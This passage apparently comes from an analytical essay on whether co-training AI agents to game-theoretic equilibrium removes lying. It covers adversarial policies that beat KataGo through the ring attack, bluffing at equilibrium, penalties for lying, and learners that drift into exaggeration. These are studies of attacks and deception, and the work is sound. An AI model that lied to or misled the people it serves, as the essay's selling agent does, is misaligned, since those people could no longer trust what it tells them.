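A better learning rule can't fix this for every game. Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that when each player sees what the others do but knows only its own payoffs, no smooth rule based only on the current state of play converges to equilibrium in every game. Rules with memory and some randomness can avoid some versions of this result.

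Computing an equilibrium directly can also be hard. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), a computer can find one in polynomial time in a two-player zero-sum game. In games that are not zero-sum, or that have more players, the problem is PPAD-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve a class of problems for which researchers have no efficient method. This result is about the worst case, and many individual games, such as the used-car game, are easy to solve.

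Even training that converges may end at a bad equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets only 1. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculates that learners who revise their choices one at a time and rarely make mistakes spend 99.995% of their time hunting hares. They favor hares because that choice is safer when the partner might make a mistake, and more training would not change this.

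The choice among equilibria matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give the same payoffs and an equilibrium policy from one training run still forms an equilibrium with an opponent's equilibrium policy from another. In other games, two agents can each be at equilibrium with their own training partner and do badly when they meet. Games with cheap talk always have a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, so convergence to equilibrium doesn't show whether a pair's messages are informative.

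### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Go should suit self-play well because it is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, and programs trained by self-play are far better at it than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, was also hard to exploit.

Researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not become a copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against early KataGo checkpoints and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

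The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power KataGo had used and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

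Repeating the attack against the patched program exposed a much more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. Search helped KataGo somewhat, but the adversary still won 95.7% of games when the patched program examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program examining ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

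This adversary plays Go badly, and its strategy works only if the opponent fails to notice that the ring is in danger. Human amateurs notice the danger and beat the adversary easily. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

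Self-play would have had to produce this strategy by chance and then keep using it long enough for KataGo to learn to counter it. A player building towards such a capture mostly makes poor moves, which lose against a copy that does not fall for them. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiment does show that a program can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to a weak one that has trained on its mistakes. A co-trained buyer could likewise be hard for its own training partner to fool and still be fooled by another seller.

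### Attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won less and less often, and eventually lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. Using a slightly different ring, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

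*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence, after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and two others. Each failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. One adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, with a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

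Their second defence resembled a small league. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it wasn't just forgetting how to beat them. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

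The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play itself is a likely cause of the weakness, since an opponent identical to the learner may not explore enough.

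The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and defending against one fixed attack took little compute. But each new version of KataGo had to learn the different rings almost separately, whereas human players treat them as the same trick. Over the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. A league for conversation would face the same computing burden if new lies were harder to find than to answer. Ma and colleagues report a similar failure in simulated team games, where retraining was not enough to stop adversarial policies and combining several policies helped only moderately.

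These experiments did not test a full league or PSRO on Go, and both groups of researchers suggest that such methods could be more robust.

### Ordinary training in games with hidden information

Games with hidden information are closer to the used-car problem, because players can bluff. Researchers long assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods would fail in these games because of the circling described above. Those methods include GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), both common in language-model training. This assumption led researchers to build the more elaborate procedures based on fictitious play and PSRO.

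Those procedures have not always worked well either. Ding and colleagues trained agents on six two-player video games, then trained a new opponent against each finished agent. In *Boxing*, the new opponent won by an average of 69 points against plain self-play, 89 against fictitious self-play, 85 against PSRO and 28 against neural fictitious self-play. Some self-play agents had learned to hide in a corner of the ring, which worked only until an opponent came looking for them. Ding and colleagues' own method, which solves a small game for equilibrium at every step, beat the new opponent by 75 points. That result partly reflects the new opponent's weakness, since a perfect opponent could at least have drawn.

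Rudolph and colleagues avoided the problem of weak attackers by calculating exploitability exactly. They used five games, each with millions of distinct situations, which made them challenging but still small enough for a computer to find the perfect opponent. One was a version of liar's dice in which two players each roll two hidden five-sided dice. They take turns making ever higher claims about how many dice show a given number, until one calls the other a liar and both reveal their dice. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves.

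Across 7,000 training runs, neither neural fictitious self-play nor PSRO outperformed PPO and two other policy-gradient methods. PSRO usually did much worse. The policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and they also won or tied in head-to-head matches between the trained policies.

The likely reason is regularisation. All three methods reward the policy for staying somewhat random and limit how far each update can move it. The reward for randomness helps damp the policy's cycling, so the latest version can settle without averaging. Rudolph and colleagues rewarded randomness more strongly than developers usually do in single-agent training, which may explain why PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons. However, the policy settles near an equilibrium of a slightly altered game, and it gets closer to an equilibrium of the original game only as the reward for randomness shrinks.

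*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that suitably regularised policy gradients get close to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the number of game states. Open-ended conversation has so many states that a polynomial bound is of little practical use, and the proofs do not cover mixed-motive games.

The experiments also have limits, since four of the five games are alike, every run stopped at 10 million steps, and the researchers tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. Low exploitability in liar's dice is still good evidence that, at least in a zero-sum game with a fixed set of claims, ordinary training can teach a policy when to bluff and when to doubt, but it doesn't mean that the policies stopped bluffing.

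Regularisation cannot help a policy learn about situations the policy never reaches. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) addresses this by starting some self-play games from selected positions, much as KataGo's developers did with rings. This lowered exploitability in long games where useful strategies are hard to find by chance. But in games with hidden information, it could bias the equilibrium the policies learn. A player's beliefs should depend on how often each hidden situation leads to what the player sees, and starting in the middle of the game changes those frequencies. If a developer started half of all used-car conversations with a seller who was about to lie about a bad car, the buyer would learn to distrust sellers more than the real market warranted.

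## Lies and bluffs that survive at equilibrium

Premise 5 of the argument is that equilibrium leaves no error to exploit. This is almost true by definition, since every player at equilibrium has correct beliefs and responds to them as well as it can. But players can still lie at equilibrium. In the used-car game, the seller keeps lying to a buyer who ignores what the seller says. In other games, the speaker keeps lying and the listener still has good reason to act on what it hears.

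### Lying, deception and damage

A lie, as before, is a message whose accepted meaning the sender knows to be false. Sobel adds that a true message is not the whole truth if it leaves other states of the world open. For example, a seller who knows that the gearbox is failing might say only that the car has a fault.

Sobel also makes the definition of deception exact. Let μ(θ | m) be the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after message m. If θ is the true state, m is deceptive when the sender could have sent some other message n, with μ(θ | n) above zero, such that

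μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that rules out the truth. In other words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with something wholly false mixed in. When there are only two possible states, this means that the truth looks less likely after m than after n.

A message is damaging if another message would have left the receiver better off in the same state, given how the receiver responds to each message. A bluff is a deceptive message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had already known the truth.

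Sobel applies these tests one state at a time, whereas equilibrium only requires beliefs to be right on average. A receiver who knows exactly how often the sender lies can still be wrong about a particular case. Lying and deception can therefore both occur in equilibrium. Either can occur without the other, because a receiver may see through a lie, and a true statement may mislead by leaving out something important.

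### A bluff that earns nothing

Two players, a bettor and a caller, compete for a pot of 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet 1. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot or call by matching the bet.

With a winning hand, the bettor gets 1 by checking. Betting gets 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls, so the bettor might as well bet every winning hand. With a losing hand, the bettor gets 0 by checking. Betting is then a bluff, which gets 1 if the caller folds and −1 if the caller calls.

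The caller loses 1 by calling a winner and gains 2, the pot plus the bet, by calling a bluff. Calling and folding are equally good when a bet is twice as likely to be a winner as a bluff. That happens when the bettor bluffs with half its losing hands, so that a third of all bets are bluffs. For the bettor to have no reason to bluff more or less often, a bluff must earn the same as a check, which is 0, so the caller must call half of all bets. At these rates neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is an equilibrium.

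A bluff earns nothing on average, yet the bettor does better than if the rules banned betting. The gain comes entirely from the bettor's winning hands, which earn 1.5 on average because the caller, who can't rule out a bluff, pays an extra 1 half the time. Losing hands earn 0. Overall the bettor averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 without betting, and the caller averages 0.25 instead of 0.5.

| Bettor | Caller | Bettor's average |
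|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Calls half the time | 0.75 |
| Bluffs with half its losing hands | Calls half the time | 0.75 |
| Never bluffs | Always folds | 0.5 |
| Always bluffs | Always folds | 1 |

Against a caller who takes every bet as proof of a strong hand and folds, constant bluffing has an exploitation gain of 1/2. Against the equilibrium caller the gain is zero, as the argument predicts. But exploitation gain compares two policies against the same partner, and in co-training the partner adapts. If the bettor permanently stopped bluffing, the caller would learn to fold to every bet, the bettor's average payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, and bluffing would become profitable again. An agent can therefore have zero exploitation gain and still depend on bluffing for a third of its average payoff.

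A bluff in this game is deceptive because it lowers the caller's probability that the hand is a loser from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas a check would have revealed the losing hand. It isn't damaging on average, since the caller wins an average of 1 against a losing hand whether the bettor bluffs or checks. Sobel's definitions fit betting only loosely, because a bet changes the receiver's stakes and the messages in his model do not. Sobel adds that a poker bluff need not be a lie, since natural language does not fix the meaning of a bet.

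### A penalty for lying

In the used-car game, a small penalty for lying isn't enough to make the seller honest, even when lying earns nothing. If the seller became honest, the buyer would become trusting again, and lying would be profitable.

Suppose the seller pays 0.3 for every lie. If the buyer never bought, the seller would tell the truth to avoid the penalty. The word "good" would then be reliable, so the buyer would start buying. Each lie about a bad car would then earn the seller 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. But if the seller lied about every bad car, "good" would carry no information and the buyer would stop buying.

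The only equilibrium is between these extremes. The seller calls every good car "good" and also calls half the bad cars "good", so a buyer who hears "good" is exactly 2/3 sure that the car is good, the minimum needed to buy. For the seller to lie about only some of the bad cars, a lie must earn the same on average as an honest "bad", which earns 0. This happens when the buyer buys 30% of the time after hearing "good".

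Out of 1,000 cars, 500 are good and 500 are bad, and the seller calls 250 of the bad ones "good". The buyer buys 30% of the 750 cars called "good", getting 150 good cars and 75 bad ones. It gains 150 on the good cars and loses 150 on the bad ones. The seller gets 225 from sales and pays 75 in penalties, leaving 150. An honest seller facing the same buyer would also make 150, by selling 150 good cars and paying no penalties. The exploitation gain is therefore zero, even though the seller lies about half its bad cars.

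The buyer ignores lies in the game without a penalty, but these lies lower the probability the buyer assigns to a bad car being bad from 1/2 to 1/3. Each one reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.6 on average compared with an honest "bad". The buyer's policy is still a best response, because the gains from good cars make up for these losses.

Raising the penalty to 0.9 would not reduce the share of bad cars that the seller lies about. The buyer would buy after "good" 90% of the time and, out of 1,000 cars, would end up with 225 bad ones instead of 75. The seller's average payoff would rise from 0.15 a round to 0.45. The penalty does revive trade, but a developer who tracked only the rate of lying would see no effect. Lying stops only when the penalty exceeds 1, the value of a sale.

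The buyer's stakes set the rate of lying here. If the buyer lost 10 on a bad car instead of 2, the seller could lie about only a tenth of its bad cars before the buyer stopped buying. When believing a lie does little harm and ignoring the truth does a lot, lies can be very common. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, note that in some animal species most alarm calls are false. They also describe capuchin monkeys that give false alarms to steal bananas from more dominant monkeys. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time, often enough to be useful to the thief.

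Higher penalties can reduce lying in some games. Sobel discusses a game of Kristóf Madarász's in which the sender is punished only if the receiver pays to check. The sender earns B for a favourable report and loses P if the receiver catches it lying, with P larger than B. It is indifferent about lying when the receiver checks a share B/P of favourable reports. The receiver's cost of checking varies, and the sender can't see it. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.25, the two states are equally likely, and the receiver's loss from a wrong estimate is the square of the error. With P = 2B, the sender lies in about 17% of unfavourable cases. With P = 4B, this falls to about 7%. With a higher penalty, only the receivers with the lowest costs need to check, and they are willing to do so even when lies are fairly rare.

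These calculations describe the equilibrium. Whether learners would settle at these rates or keep circling around them is a separate question.

### Inflated language and ignored lies

Some lies at equilibrium mislead nobody. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what is now the standard model of cheap talk between parties whose interests partly conflict. A sender knows a number, and a receiver chooses one. Suppose the sender's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's choice and that side's ideal.

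If the receiver believed the sender's reports, the sender would add 0.1 to each one, so exact honesty cannot last. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the two messages.

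The sender could describe these two cases accurately, as "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Sobel shows that, in the standard model, any equilibrium has another with the same outcomes in which the sender reports honestly but incompletely. The same is true of any cheap-talk equilibrium in which the sender doesn't randomise. If the sender does randomise, the language also needs words for probabilities, such as "good with probability 2/3".

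Relabelling works only if messages carry no penalty. In the game with a penalty, the amount depends on the accepted meaning of the seller's words, so the seller can't swap words without changing its payoff.

Like other cheap-talk equilibria that influence the receiver, this one has a dishonest version with the same outcomes. The sender could say "0.9" for every number below 0.3 and "1" for every number above it. Almost all its reports would then be false, but the receiver would learn exactly as much. Sobel points out that a shared language and correct expectations do not guarantee that players will use words in the accepted way.

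Sobel cites joint work with Navin Kartik that gives a reason to expect inflated labels. In their version of the model, a higher report can never lead the receiver to choose a lower number. If players also rule out, step by step, any strategy that another one matches or beats in every case, the remaining equilibrium uses the highest messages available. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the sender in the example would say "9" for low numbers and "10" for high ones.

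A sender whose number is 0.5 wants the receiver to choose 0.6. If it says "5", the receiver chooses at most 0.15, its response to "9". If it says "10", the receiver chooses 0.65, so the sender does strictly better by lying than by telling the plain truth. The exploitation gain, as usually calculated, is positive even though the receiver interprets every inflated report correctly. As with the receivers in Crawford's experiment who discount every report, training would reinforce the false report, which makes this a harder problem for the argument than bluffing is.

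Sobel calls exaggeration that everyone discounts "puffery", and mentions product claims and letters of recommendation as everyday cases. Such exaggeration can survive even when lying lowers the sender's payoff. In one version of the model of Kartik and colleagues, the sender's payoff falls further the further its report is from the truth. The sender exaggerates anyway, and a strategic receiver still works out the true state.

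A true message can also harm the receiver. A sender whose number is 0.31 can truthfully say "above 0.3", which leads the receiver to choose 0.65. The false message "below 0.3" would have led the receiver to choose 0.15, which is much closer to 0.31. The true message is therefore damaging by Sobel's definition, although the receiver does better on average by listening to the sender than by ignoring them.

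Counting the ignored lies in the original used-car game, there are three ways for lying to continue at equilibrium:

| Type of lie | Example | Listener's response | Lying compared with plain truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationed lies | Bluffs, or used cars with a penalty | Acts on the message some of the time | Earns the same |
| Inflated language | Letters of recommendation | Discounts the message correctly | Earns more |
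| Ignored lies | Used cars without a penalty | Takes no notice | Earns the same |

### Does an expected lie still deceive?

Philosophers disagree about whether a signal can deceive an audience that has already allowed for the possibility of deception. In their favourite example, male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly towards the flashes of receptive females, but females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the flash and eat the males that come.

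Zack M. Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, works through a version with invented species. Before seeing any flash, a male expects a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so when a predator starts to imitate them, the male's probability that it is facing a predator drops from 1/6 to 0. Once males have adapted, a flash rules out only "nothing" and doubles the other two probabilities, to 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. When a predator flashes, the male now gives the truth a higher probability than it did before seeing the flash.

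Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, conclude that the adapted male is not misled, and therefore not deceived. They compare the flash to a game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups. If you lift a cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, but you have learned something true and nobody has misled you. In their view, the predator is sneaky but only withholds information.

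Davis finds this unsatisfying, because the predator is still using the mates' signal to make males approach. A comment on the post gives a case where the formal test seems to fail. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses give the right direction, and the rest give the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. By Davis's measure, which depends only on the probability of the truth, the lie has left the seeker better informed. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker heads south, directly away from the object.

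Whether the lie misled depends partly on how the accuracy of beliefs is scored, and Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that philosophers have not agreed on a method. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities, so 0 is perfect. In the seeker's case it rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so by this measure the lie did mislead.

Whether a signal is deceptive also depends on the baseline. Fallis and Lewis compare the listener's beliefs with what they were before the signal, while Sobel compares them with what another message would have produced. An honest "north" would have given north a probability of 2/3, so "south" is deceptive by Sobel's definition. The firefly's flash is not deceptive by that definition, at least if the predator's only alternative is to stay dark, because a male that sees no flash concludes that there is nothing there. Sobel's baseline is stricter about withheld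 information, because under it a seller who could credibly reveal a fault but reveals only part of it deceives the buyer, even if the buyer ends up better informed than before.

Skyrms and Barrett distinguish a signal's meaning from the information it carries. They take its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" means wolf because people shout it to warn others, and it would still mean that if most shouts were false. The predator's flash therefore means "I am a receptive female of your species", which is false no matter how well the males have adapted. Jonathan Birch reaches a similar result in *Propositional content in signalling systems* by taking a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal.

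Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they offer a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead the male.

The dispute makes little difference for the rationed lies in the betting and penalty games. These lies lower the listener's probability for the truth from 1/2 to 1/3, so they are misleading under both baselines. Even Fallis and Lewis's earlier paper gave an example of real deception at equilibrium. In their invented mating game, females of one type sometimes send a signal that usually comes from another, which lowers the male's probability for the true type from 1/3 to 2/9.

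The dispute matters more for inflated and ignored lies, which raise the question of whether a model behaves acceptably when it keeps making false statements to a partner who sees through them. Skyrms and Barrett's approach suits language models well. A model's English gets its meaning from ordinary use, not from the negotiations it trains on, so calling a bad car "good" is still false even if the training partner has learned to discount the word. A customer who has not learned to discount it may take it literally.

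### Programs that bluff

Game-playing programs show that bluffing survives in practice as well as in theory. The most precise evidence comes from Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em introduced in 2015, whose strategy includes bluffs. According to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)*, a perfect counter-strategy would win only 0.000986 big blinds a game from it on average. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds a game. Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's whole strategy would not know whether a particular bet was a bluff.

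Stratego is a much larger game, in which two players move armies of 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash by self-play. Their algorithm changes the rewards to penalize each player for moving away from a reference policy. Like a reward for randomness, this lets the players settle on a policy, which then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In two-player zero-sum games, the exact version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium of the original game, not just of an altered one.

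DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked matches against human experts. Although its training aimed only at equilibrium, it bluffed by passing off weak pieces as strong and strong pieces as weak. In one match it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a weak piece. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains that the human player mistook the Scout for DeepNash's 10, the strongest piece, and tried to ambush it with a Spy, which the Scout captured.

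The researchers call these moves bluffs, but they involved no false statement. DeepNash's exploitability has no published figure, because finding a best response in a game of this size is computationally intractable. Its results show that the opponents it met found it hard to beat, which is weaker evidence than a low exploitability figure would be, as the Go attacks showed. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) has since described a system that reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars.

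Liar's poker is closer to conversation, because players make claims. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands. A bid of "four 2s" stands unless another player raises it. If all the other players challenge it, the bidder can let the players count the digits or make one higher bid, called a rebid. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm adapted from DeepNash's to train a program named Solly to play small versions of this game.

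In 100 three-player hands against two human experts, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands and each expert in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as Solly bluffing more. Rebidding is an imperfect measure of bluffing, since a player with a strong hand may also rebid, but the difference is large. Solly won 54% of the hands. Its average winnings were 0.17 units a hand with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain to show that it was better than the experts.

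To estimate how exploitable Solly was, the researchers froze versions of it from different points in training and trained a new opponent against each. The new opponent won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones, where 2 would mean winning every round with a successful bid. Self-play made Solly considerably harder to exploit but did not bring it to equilibrium. The 0.25 is a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge with three players, so some of Solly's extra bluffing may be a mistake.

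Dewey and colleagues also had Solly play 1,000 two-player hands against each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, neither of which had special training for the game. Solly won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both models bid by estimating the probabilities of the hidden digits and generally assumed that other players were not bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used the rebid.

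## What reinforcement learners do when they can send messages

Most of the programs that learned to bluff played zero-sum games, where theory gives good reason to expect learners to converge. Premise 4, that continued training brings both sides to equilibrium, is harder to defend for sellers and buyers, because in a mixed-motive game with messages the rate of lying can keep rising and falling for as long as training lasts.

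### The used-car game goes in circles

With a penalty of 0.3 for each lie, the used-car game has an equilibrium in which the seller calls half the bad cars "good" and the buyer buys 30% of the cars called "good". If the buyer buys more often, a lie earns more on average than the penalty takes away, so the seller lies more. Once the seller lies about more than half the bad cars, buying cars called "good" loses money on average, so the buyer buys less.

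Suppose both sides learn by small adjustments, each in proportion to how much the change would earn. To keep things simple, the seller always calls good cars "good" and the buyer never buys after "bad". Let x be the share of bad cars the seller lies about and y the share of "good" cars the buyer buys. Then

dx/dt = (y − 0.3)/2 and dy/dt = 1/2 − x.

Under these equations, (x − 1/2)² + (y − 0.3)²/2 never changes, so the two rates travel around an ellipse with the equilibrium at its centre. If both start at 50%, they pass through four stages and then repeat them:

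| Stage | Bad cars called "good" | "Good" cars bought | Extra reward from a lie | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most trust | 50%, rising | 50% | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Most lying | 64% | 30%, falling | 0 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Least trust | 50%, falling | 10% | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Least lying | 36% | 30%, rising | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Over a full cycle the seller averages 0.15 and the buyer 0, the same as at equilibrium. The seller gains by lying when the buyer is trusting, but loses the same amount in penalties when the buyer is suspicious. Garrido-Merchán describes a general result that covers this case. When two players with two actions each learn by very small steps of this kind, their average payoffs approach the equilibrium payoffs, whether they reach an equilibrium or circle it. They circle it if and only if the only equilibrium requires both to randomise.

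Real training moves in steps of finite size, which makes the cycles widen. If each side moves by a tenth of the slope at every update, a cycle takes about 89 updates and is about a quarter wider than the one before. By the third cycle, the buyer stops buying altogether for a while. Smaller steps slow the widening but don't prevent it. The swings have a limit because a lie is worth only 0.7 even if the buyer buys every car described as "good".

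A reward for randomness can help damp the cycle, as in the card and board games. In another method, each learner takes a trial step, works out the adjustment it would make from there, and applies that adjustment at its original position. Garrido-Merchán tests this on a simple game with the same rotation. Over 200 updates, ordinary learning moves the players from a distance of 1.41 from equilibrium to 3.83, while the look-ahead version brings them to within 0.52. A third method varies the step size according to whether a learner is doing better or worse than some reference. Developers have to choose to use such methods, though, and they may not be able to see from a reward curve that they need to. The seller's reward here swings between 0 and 0.30, but a curve smoothed over several cycles would look flat.

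### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learner with many more messages than the used-car seller's two, in a version of Crawford and Sobel's number game. The sender sees one of K evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and sends one of K messages. As before, losses are squared distances, and the sender wants the receiver's choice to exceed the true number by b, its bias.

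The sender uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table that estimates how well each message works for each number. After each round, it moves the estimate it just used partway towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries others and never stops experimenting entirely.

The receiver doesn't need to learn, because it knows the sender's current policy, including how often the sender experiments. It always chooses the average of the numbers that could have produced the message, and it doesn't try to train the sender by punishing messages it dislikes. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb that sends price advice to many hosts, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone.

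When the sender and receiver have the same interests (b = 0), they learn to communicate almost perfectly. On a scale where 0 is the receiver's payoff without messages and 1 is its payoff with perfect information, Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 possible values, any policy the sender settles on scores at least 0.98. This minimum approaches 1 as the number of values grows. In 1,000 simulations that started with babbling, the final scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995.

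Babbling breaks down because learning amplifies small chance differences in how the sender uses messages. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for low numbers, the receiver learns to respond to it with a slightly lower choice. That makes the message more rewarding to send for low numbers and less rewarding for high ones, so the sender uses it more selectively, and the receiver responds with an even lower choice.

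Yet no simulation ended with perfect information, even among the 1,000 that started with it, because the sender experiments. Suppose a tenth of its messages are random. On hearing the message for 0.10, the receiver allows for this and chooses 0.14, which is closer to the overall average of 0.5. If the sender's number is 0.10, it does better to send the message for 0.05, which leads the receiver to choose 0.095. So the sender learns to exaggerate, although neither side has any reason to mislead the other. As more numbers share a message, the receiver becomes more cautious about the extremes, and the sender ends up using one message for a group of numbers near each end of the scale. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always avoids this.

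### The escalator

A biased sender, by contrast, never settles on a single policy when b is more than half the gap between neighbouring numbers (0.025 when there are 21 numbers) and the remaining experimentation is small enough. Calvano and colleagues prove that any single policy it settled on would have to be near an equilibrium of the one-round game, and that it has zero probability of settling near any such equilibrium, including the babbling equilibrium.

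In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. The sender used the same message for a group of the highest numbers, and this part of its policy was stable. For lower numbers, it came close to revealing the exact value, but the messages it used kept changing.

With a bias of 0.1, a sender whose number is 0.20 wants the receiver to choose 0.30. If each number starts with its own message, this sender learns to send the message for 0.30. Senders with 0.20 and 0.30 now both send that message, and the receiver responds with 0.25. This is too low for the sender with 0.30, which wants 0.40, so it switches to the message for 0.40. The same thing happens all along the lower part of the scale.

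When the sender stops using its message for 0, there is no lower number for which it could start using that message. Soon the message appears only in random experiments, which are equally likely for every number, so the receiver responds to it with 0.5. A sender with 0.40 wants exactly that response, so the message that once meant the lowest number comes to mean a number near the middle, and senders with lower numbers then start to use it too. Calvano and colleagues call this rotation an "escalator".

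Both sides did better on the escalator than in the best equilibrium of the one-round game. The receiver answers each message with the average of the numbers it is sent for, so its errors average to zero, and the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b². Better information therefore helps both of them, even though the sender is always tempted to exaggerate. In the earlier example, with a bias of 0.1 and numbers from 0 to 1, the receiver loses 0.031 on average in the best equilibrium and the sender loses 0.041. Perfect information would reduce these losses to 0 and 0.01, and the escalator brings them closer to those values.

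This complicates premise 2 as well as premise 4. Under premise 2, a misleading message benefits the sender only when its partner responds wrongly. This receiver always responds correctly to the sender's current policy, yet the sender still finds an exaggeration that earns more reward than the message it has been using, because the receiver can't respond to a single change of message before the sender has collected its reward.

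The messages in this model had no prior meaning, so the sender could not strictly lie. Calvano and colleagues also gave each number a natural message, either by penalising the sender slightly for departing from it or by having some receivers take messages at face value. The same patterns appeared, and the learners favoured the natural vocabulary. Calvano and colleagues think this helps naive receivers. But when the sender is biased, a receiver who takes a shifting vocabulary literally will misread some messages.

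### What if the receiver is slow?

The escalation is harmless to the receiver only because the receiver adapts quickly enough. Calvano and colleagues find the same results when the receiver learns, provided it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, because the sender would train against an outdated response and could overcorrect. The sender's policy might then grow more extreme until the cycles widened or collapsed into babbling.

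The used-car equations give some support to the first part of this conjecture. If the buyer adjusts ten times more slowly than the seller, from the same starting point, the share of bad cars the seller lies about swings between 5% and 95% instead of between 36% and 64%, and each cycle lasts about three times as long. The buyer loses most shortly before lying peaks, when it is still buying fairly often. Its loss then is about 0.16 a round rather than 0.05. A buyer who adjusts ten times faster than the seller keeps the share between 46% and 54%. Gains and losses cancel over a whole cycle in all three cases, but with a slow buyer the bad periods last much longer, and training could end during one.

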